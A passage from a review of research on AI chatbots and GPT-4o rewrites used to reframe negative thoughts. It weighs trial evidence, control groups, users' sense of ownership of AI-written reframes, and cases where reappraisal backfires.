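- **Structure or natural conversation.** Many people liked having their thoughts put in order, while others felt that the chatbot was reading from a script. One complained of questions they had already answered.
- **Context or brevity.** Someone with a complicated problem wanted more time to explain it. Another person said their problem was too basic to need so many turns.
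- **Sympathy or restraint.** Some found the chatbot kind, and others disliked a machine imitating empathy. One noticed "lots of validation" and would have preferred a challenge.

The fixed questions also depend on a kinder interpretation being available. One employee objected that the chatbot treated everyone involved as reasonable, although the other team had already shown they weren't. That employee may need a manager's help more than a new perspective. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that reappraisal doesn't suit every situation, particularly when the stress comes from several people.

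Both papers report no conflicts of interest. Neither study can show that its chatbot caused the improvement, because neither shows what would have happened without it. Held and colleagues' participants may have improved because they had an easier month, and the doubts about the relief of Mental Health America's users also apply to the employees' relief.

### What happened to people who learned about trout

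*A crowdsourced megastudy of 12 digital single-session interventions for depression* (Kaveladze, Voelkel and colleagues, 2026) shows how much people can improve without any relevant help. A single-session intervention is a psychological exercise designed to help in one sitting. The 7,505 participants, all US adults with at least moderate symptoms of depression, completed either one of 12 such exercises, each about ten minutes long, or a lesson about trout that required similar attention.

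After four weeks, the people who had learned about trout scored 2.99 points lower on a 27-point depression questionnaire, a fall of 0.58 standard deviations. Learning about trout is unlikely to have caused this. The study admitted only people with high scores, and many of them were probably having an unusually bad fortnight when they joined, so their scores would tend to fall anyway. The fall is nearly twice as large as any in the Socrates 2.0 study. Participants in that study had less room to improve by chance because they weren't selected for severe symptoms, but the comparison still shows why a before-and-after difference of 0.3 standard deviations is weak evidence that a treatment works.

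Three of the 12 exercises dealt with negative thoughts in ways that bear on reframing tools:

| Exercise | What people did | Extra fall in depression after four weeks, compared with trout |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive Cognitive Reappraisal | Read about reframing, then reframed a thought of their own | 0.76 points |
| AI-Assisted Personalized Narrative | Described a negative thought and read a model's story about someone who overcame it | 0.24 points |
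| Reframing Negative Thoughts | Listened to an audio guide to challenging negative thoughts | None |

The first had the largest effect of all 12, and the third had the smallest. Kaveladze and colleagues suggest that the audio programme may have been less effective because it didn't have listeners apply the idea to their own lives. The AI story was personal, but the model, rather than the participant, worked out how to overcome the thought. That might explain the story's small effect, though the differences between the exercises are too uncertain to show it.

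Even the best result was a modest 0.15 standard deviations, and it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of exercises they had tested. Right after the session, the same exercise had raised people's confidence that they could find ways to reach their goals by 0.37 standard deviations more than the trout lesson. Nearly all the exercises had some immediate benefit like this, but most of it had faded four weeks later.

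After four weeks, people who had completed an exercise were also, on average, slightly less ready to make changes than people who had learned about trout. The exercise group may have been disappointed when their initial hopes weren't met. Or the trout group, who had signed up to test a mental health resource, may still have been waiting for one.

### The same exercises in a workbook

A trout lesson controls for time and attention, but to find out whether the AI adds anything to the exercise, researchers have to give the control group the same exercise without the AI. McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) came closest to doing this in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*. They randomly assigned 540 US adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression to six weeks with either Limbic Care, an app that teaches CBT through conversation, or a digital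 workbook with the same lessons and exercises. The researchers had developed the app.

People used the app for 61 minutes on average and the workbook for 16, though the workbook figure may be a little low because some people had printed it. They also found the app easier to use and more personal. But depression scores fell by 2.67 points with the app and 2.68 with the workbook. Anxiety scores fell by 2.46 and 3.13 points, and the difference between the groups' rates of improvement was not significant.

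The extra 45 minutes with the app therefore did not measurably improve symptoms. Both versions may have worked, with most of the benefit coming early, or neither may have done much. The trial had no untreated group, so its results can't rule out either explanation. McFadyen and colleagues argue that symptoms fell more than they usually do for people on a waiting list, and that people who used either version for longer improved faster. But people who are getting better may find it easier to keep using the app. Depression scores also fell slightly less than among the people who had learned about trout, although those people had started with much higher scores.

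Anxiety fell more among users who chose the app's guided sessions, in which the model explores a problem and picks a suitable exercise. But people who chose these sessions may have been more motivated from the start, so a fair test would assign people to them at random.

The courses covered sleep and worry as well as low mood, and included activities other than reframing. No published trial seems to have compared an AI reframing tool with the same exercise on a worksheet and then followed people for weeks. The Crisp trial came closest to a comparison with an equally engaging chat. Its supportive chatbot, which did no restructuring, produced about three quarters as much relief as the one that did, but the trial measured emotions only before and after the conversation.

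### Why trials of whole therapy chatbots can't answer the question

Trials of whole therapy chatbots are larger and often more impressive, but they test many components at once. The best-known recent example is Shoshani's *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, published in JAMA Network Open in April 2026. About 1,000 distressed Israeli students received 12 weeks of access to a chatbot called Kai, group therapy with psychologists, or a place on a waiting list. Among those with clinical levels of anxiety, 57.9% of Kai's users recovered to nonclinical levels, compared with 14.4% in group therapy and 9.8% on the waiting list, according to HCPLive's *Conversational AI Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes*. Shoshani is also chief psychologist at Kai.ai, the company behind the chatbot. Reichman University's *Therapy at your fingertips* describes Kai as combining CBT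 with several other therapies, breathing exercises, reflective writing, a memory of past conversations and a human support team on call day and night. Kai's users might still have improved if it had done no reframing. The same is true of Therabot, which reduced depression and anxiety more than a waiting list did, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025).

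*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* compared a version of the Woebot chatbot that used generative AI with one that followed fixed rules. Neither the 160 participants nor the researchers knew who had which version. This design can isolate the effect of generative AI, but not of reframing. The trial lasted only two weeks.

*Identifying the Active Ingredients of a Behavioral-Activation-Based Digital Single-Session Intervention* tested every combination of three parts of a short exercise on 889 people. The parts were an explanation of the idea, stories from other people, and a plan of action. Only the plan had a significant effect of its own on depression. Overit would suit the same kind of test, in which some people would only tell their story to a sympathetic model and others would go on to the phases that challenge the belief.

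## Whether a reframe written by AI feels like one's own

A person can feel calmer after reading a reframe and still see it as someone else's opinion. In *Rewriting the Self*, Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues studied an extreme case of this problem by having a model rewrite people's own accounts of a stressful experience. The rewrites were in the first person, so the new view read as something the person had said.

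Researchers who study writing tools use the term "psychological ownership" for the feeling that a text is one's own. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) distinguishes it from legal ownership. It also differs from authorship, since people may claim authorship of AI-generated text without feeling that the text is their own, according to *Vibe Interventions* (2026).

### A journal entry with hidden edits

In the summer of 2024, 28 people spent 10 to 15 minutes writing, as if in a journal, about something that was causing them stress. The instructions told them to "really let go" and explore their deepest feelings. GPT-4o then rewrote the entry in several steps, which the participants never saw:

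1. It listed the main thoughts and feelings and looked for cognitive distortions.
2. It questioned whether the thoughts were accurate and suggested other perspectives.
3. It replaced negative or distorted thoughts with more balanced ones.
4. It acknowledged the person's feelings, identified the values behind them and suggested ways to act on those values.
5. It worked all this into a new version of the entry, which had to keep the person's style but be "more positive, motivating".

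The prompts include a worked example about someone who finds no meaning in their research. Step 2 raises a good question, whether the research really has no meaning or things are just especially hard at the moment. But the finished rewrite says that the person can seek meaningful experiences in daily life while pursuing their professional goals, and doesn't mention the research. The example may have led GPT-4o to write vague reframes.

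Participants answered the same questions after writing their entry and again after reading GPT-4o's version. They rated the strength of their emotion and completed a ten-word version of the PANAS questionnaire. They also rated three statements about the text: that it represented their current self, that it represented the self they aspired to be, and that they identified it "as my own writing".

| Measure | Average change | Share of participants |
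|---|---|---|
| Strength of the emotion, out of 10 | −1.39 | Fell for 75.0% |
| Negative emotions, from 1 to 5 | −0.61 | Fell for 60.7% |
| Positive emotions, from 1 to 5 | +0.05 | Rose for 32.1%, fell for 28.6% |
| Represents my current self, from 1 to 5 | −1.29 | Fell for 67.9% |
| Represents my aspired self, from 1 to 5 | +0.61 | Rose for 53.6% |
| Is my own writing, from 1 to 5 | −1.93 | Fell for 78.6% |

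Bad feelings eased, while good feelings hardly changed. But the study had no control group, and participants gave their first ratings just after immersing themselves in a stressful subject. Many would probably have calmed down whatever they read.

The fall in ownership isn't very surprising, because the statement was about who wrote the text, and GPT-4o had written it. A participant could truthfully disagree with the statement and still fully adopt the new view. It's more surprising that about a fifth of the participants didn't rate the model's text lower than their own entry.

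The rating for the current self is more informative, but it would probably have fallen even if participants had written the reframes themselves, because a reframe has to differ from what the person thinks now. A second group that rewrote its own entries would have shown how much of the drop was due to the AI.

The participants were also an unusual group. All but one were graduate students, none was over 34, and none reported a current diagnosis or treatment for a mental health condition. People in serious distress might identify less with the hopeful person in the rewrite, or might be more grateful for the rewrite.

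### Mirror, another self or stranger

In interviews, some participants said the rewrite mirrored their own thoughts. One noticed that GPT-4o had used "often" where a flat statement would have been "too absolute", and said, "I feel like I'm being heard."

Others felt they were reading about another self, based on their words but more positive than they were. One woman found this "inspired self" encouraging. Another participant compared the experience to "watching myself act in a TV drama".

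A third reaction was to treat GPT-4o as an outsider giving advice, even though the text was written in the first person. One participant said they didn't care what AI thought "because it doesn't think", and compared it to a stranger whose praise meant nothing to them.

Yang and colleagues explain these reactions by how closely the text resembled the person's view of themselves. A text that resembled it closely felt like a mirror, one that resembled it partly felt like another self, and one that resembled it little felt like an outsider. This explanation is plausible, but they developed it from the interviews afterwards, and people who like a text may be more inclined to recognize themselves in it.

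The participant who felt heard because of the word "often" complained elsewhere that GPT-4o was "putting words in my mouth". They said they would accept ideas from a clearly separate voice, "as long as it doesn't pretend to be me". Another participant objected when GPT-4o gave them tasks in sentences that began with "I". First-person text may therefore work better for summarizing what someone feels than for giving advice.

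Some people had written to record what happened to them, and a hopeful rewrite worked against that purpose. One woman had described worrying until the last moment. GPT-4o gave her story a happy ending and, she said, "smoothed over all the jagged parts I wanted to keep". Another participant said the positive tone made their "dark side seem even darker". Reactions like these might help explain why visitors to Mental Health America's website tended to choose the less positive of two reframes.

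### A student who couldn't visit his family

One participant wrote about his visa status, which prevented him from visiting his family. GPT-4o's rewrite included the line "I can find ways to stay connected and supported", which he called "empty talk". He said the rewrite made him feel inadequate, because it "expects me to have steps I can take, but I really can't". He would have preferred simple comfort, such as being told he had done well and tried his best.

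If the visa really does prevent the visit, then "I can't visit my family" contains no distortion. It's a description of the situation, and no reframe can make it false. But people often attach other thoughts to a painful fact, and those may be wrong. Suppose the student had one of these thoughts:

| Thought | What it is | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| "My visa keeps me from seeing my family." | A fact he can't change | Acknowledge how painful it is, without looking for an error |
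| "By the time I can go home, we'll be strangers." | A prediction | Ask what makes him think so, then look for a more balanced view |
| "There's no point asking the university for help." | A prediction about something he could try | Help him find out whether it's true |

GPT-4o's instructions didn't cover the first case. The prompt's request for "any" distortions allows for there being none, but the later steps still require the model to challenge the thoughts and make the text more positive. As with the tweet about rent money, the result presented an outside obstacle as something for the person to work on.

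A single entry doesn't always give a model enough information to tell these cases apart. Someone who writes that they can't travel may mean that the law forbids it, that they might not get back in, or that they're afraid to ask. The model would have to prompt the writer for the reason before deciding whether the thought needs a reframe.

### When reappraisal backfires

Before language models could write reframes, Ford and Troy (2019) reviewed evidence that people's attempts at reappraisal often fail. In laboratory studies, between a third and a half of participants felt worse when they tried it than when they responded naturally. In a diary study, nearly half of those who tried it on their most stressful events rated their success as slight at best.

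Successful reappraisal can be harmful too, because unpleasant emotions often prompt useful action. In an economic game, people who used reappraisal to reduce emotions such as outrage accepted more unfair offers. People who play down a partner's aggression may be more likely to stay in an abusive relationship.

Whether reappraisal helps seems to depend largely on whether the person can change the situation. In a 2013 study, researchers measured people's skill at reappraisal by asking them to think more positively about film clips. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Keeping Emotions in Check May Not Always Benefit Psychological Health*, skilled reappraisers had fewer symptoms of depression than less skilled people when their stress was uncontrollable, as when a spouse was ill, but more symptoms when they had more control over its source.

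Mindful's *Should We Always Look for Silver Linings?* describes a study of daily life with a similar result. Participants answered questions about ten times a day for a week, and those with higher well-being used reappraisal more in situations they couldn't control than in those they could. Neither result proves that reappraisal caused the difference. For example, depression may itself make it harder to act on solvable problems.

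By this reasoning, reappraisal should have suited the student with the visa problem, because he couldn't change his situation. It may have failed because GPT-4o suggested things for him to do, as if he could control the problem. A different reframe, perhaps one about what the separation did or didn't mean about him as a son or brother, might have worked better.

But Ford and Troy describe an exception, which they call a paradox. Racial oppression is hard for an individual to control, yet among Latinx people who faced a lot of it in the United States, those who used reappraisal more had more symptoms of depression. Perhaps such situations offer few believable alternative interpretations. Ford and Troy also speculate that reappraisal can invalidate a person's experience of oppression. People may then feel bad about feeling better, because their anger reflected something they value. Reappraising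 a visa rule that separates a family could have a similar effect, though one student's remarks can't show that it did.

Ford and Troy suspect that reappraisal is especially likely to feel inauthentic, because it involves rejecting one's first interpretation. If they're right, some of the loss of authenticity that *Rewriting the Self* reported came from reframing itself, and a therapist's suggestion might have had the same effect.

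### Reframes in the user's own voice

Hearing a reframe in one's own voice might make it feel more personal, or make it more obvious that the words are not one's own. *Leveraging AI-Generated Emotional Self-Voice to Nudge People towards their Ideal Selves* (Fang, Chua and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that produces such reframes. Participants described a goal they had failed to reach and a habit they were struggling to form, then listed five adjectives for their ideal self. GPT-4o wrote what that ideal self would say. One program spoke the words expressively, and another converted the speech into a clone of the participant's voice, based on about a minute of recordings.

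The researchers randomly divided 60 US adults into three equal groups. One group read the response and heard it in their own voice, another only read it, and the third received no response and imagined what their ideal self would say. Resilience, confidence and motivation rose across the groups, and mood generally improved. The group that heard the voice had the highest average scores for mood, confidence and motivation afterwards, but hearing the voice wasn't consistently better than only reading or imagining. The groups didn't differ significantly in how similar people felt to their ideal self.

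The improvement in the third group suggests that people may not need the voice, or even the AI, to benefit from this exercise. But the study had no group that did nothing. It was also a weak test of hearing one's own voice, because participants rated the clone's similarity to their own voice only 2.90 out of 5 on average.

The voice may also have had an unwanted effect. When asked why they had failed to reach their goal, people who had heard it emphasized personal shortcomings, such as a lack of confidence, while the other groups put more emphasis on outside causes. With 20 people in each group, this could be chance, but it's the opposite of the shift that Zhou and colleagues want a reframe to produce.

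People who received a written response could adjust how positive it was on a scale from −3 to +3, and on average they made it more positive. This seems to conflict with the choices of Mental Health America's visitors, but the type of problem may explain the difference. Average settings were between 1.2 and 1.5 for the habit but only between 0.6 and 0.9 for the failed goal, so people may want more cheerfulness when they need encouragement than when something has gone wrong. Preferences varied widely, and some people made the response more negative to match their experience.

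He, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?*, adapted the method for exercise. For a week, ten people listened to a motivational clip in their own cloned voice before doing wall-sits and crunches. Their performance didn't reliably improve more than that of nine people who got neutral instructions, and many found the clips funny or distracting. Speech may not be necessary, since *Future You* (2025) reports a randomized study of 92 people in which an AI version of the person's future self improved emotional well-being compared with a neutral control, whether it was presented as text, a voice or a lifelike avatar.

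*CyberSelf* (2026) describes a virtual reality system in which a double with the user's face and cloned voice describes the user's problem and the user gives it advice. Any reframe therefore comes from the user. The idea draws on research showing that people reason more wisely about other people's problems than about their own.

Twenty-four young adults in China tried the system with text alone, with text and voice, and with the full double. Their mood and anxiety improved with every version, most with the full double. But participants advised themselves in every version, so the study can't show whether giving advice works better than receiving a reframe. The researchers also didn't measure ownership.

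### Choices, edits and context

Yang and colleagues propose that tools offer several reframes that vary in optimism. One participant said they would reject a single prescribed solution but be more receptive to a choice. Mental Health America's tool already offers three suggestions, but Sharma and colleagues' trials didn't compare offering three with offering one.

A second proposal is to let people edit the text. Participants edited GPT-4o's text only after rating it, so the study can't show whether editing made it feel more like their own. The edits do show what bothered people. One person changed a sentence committing them to embrace their identity and values, because "committing is hard" and they weren't confident enough to say it aloud.

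Research on other kinds of writing supports this proposal. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) reports that people felt more ownership of stories when they wrote longer prompts. It also cites studies in which people felt more ownership if they worked AI suggestions into a text by hand, and less if the AI wrote the text instead of editing it. A reframing tool could apply this by asking the user for a first attempt and then commenting on it.

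Imitating the user's style is less certain to help. Yang and colleagues cite research in which it strengthened users' sense of ownership, but *Vibe Interventions* cites an experiment in which giving users more influence over the text strengthened it and personalization alone did not. Some participants found GPT-4o's tone unnatural even though it had instructions to preserve each participant's style.

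Ownership could affect what people do as well as how comfortable they feel. In *Optimized but Unowned* (2026), people felt less ownership of goals written by a language model, and ownership predicted whether they later took action. Ownership dropped most among people with little confidence in their abilities. If reframes work the same way, a ready-made one might be least useful to the people who most need help. However, someone may benefit from a reframe just by believing it, without having to act on it as they would a goal.

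The researchers also want models to have more context, for example from earlier journal entries or smartphone data. Some participants said they wouldn't trust the advice without it. The evidence from reframing tools that context helps is modest so far, since asking Mental Health America's users about their situation made the reframes only slightly more helpful. Years of journal entries would give a model far more context, but users would have to share very private writing.

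Yang and colleagues see the visa case as an example of missing context. But the student had already told GPT-4o the most important fact, that he couldn't visit his family. If the model had known more about them, it might have made a better suggestion than staying connected. Even then, he wouldn't have received the comfort he wanted if the instructions still required the model to challenge his thoughts and add steps for him to take.
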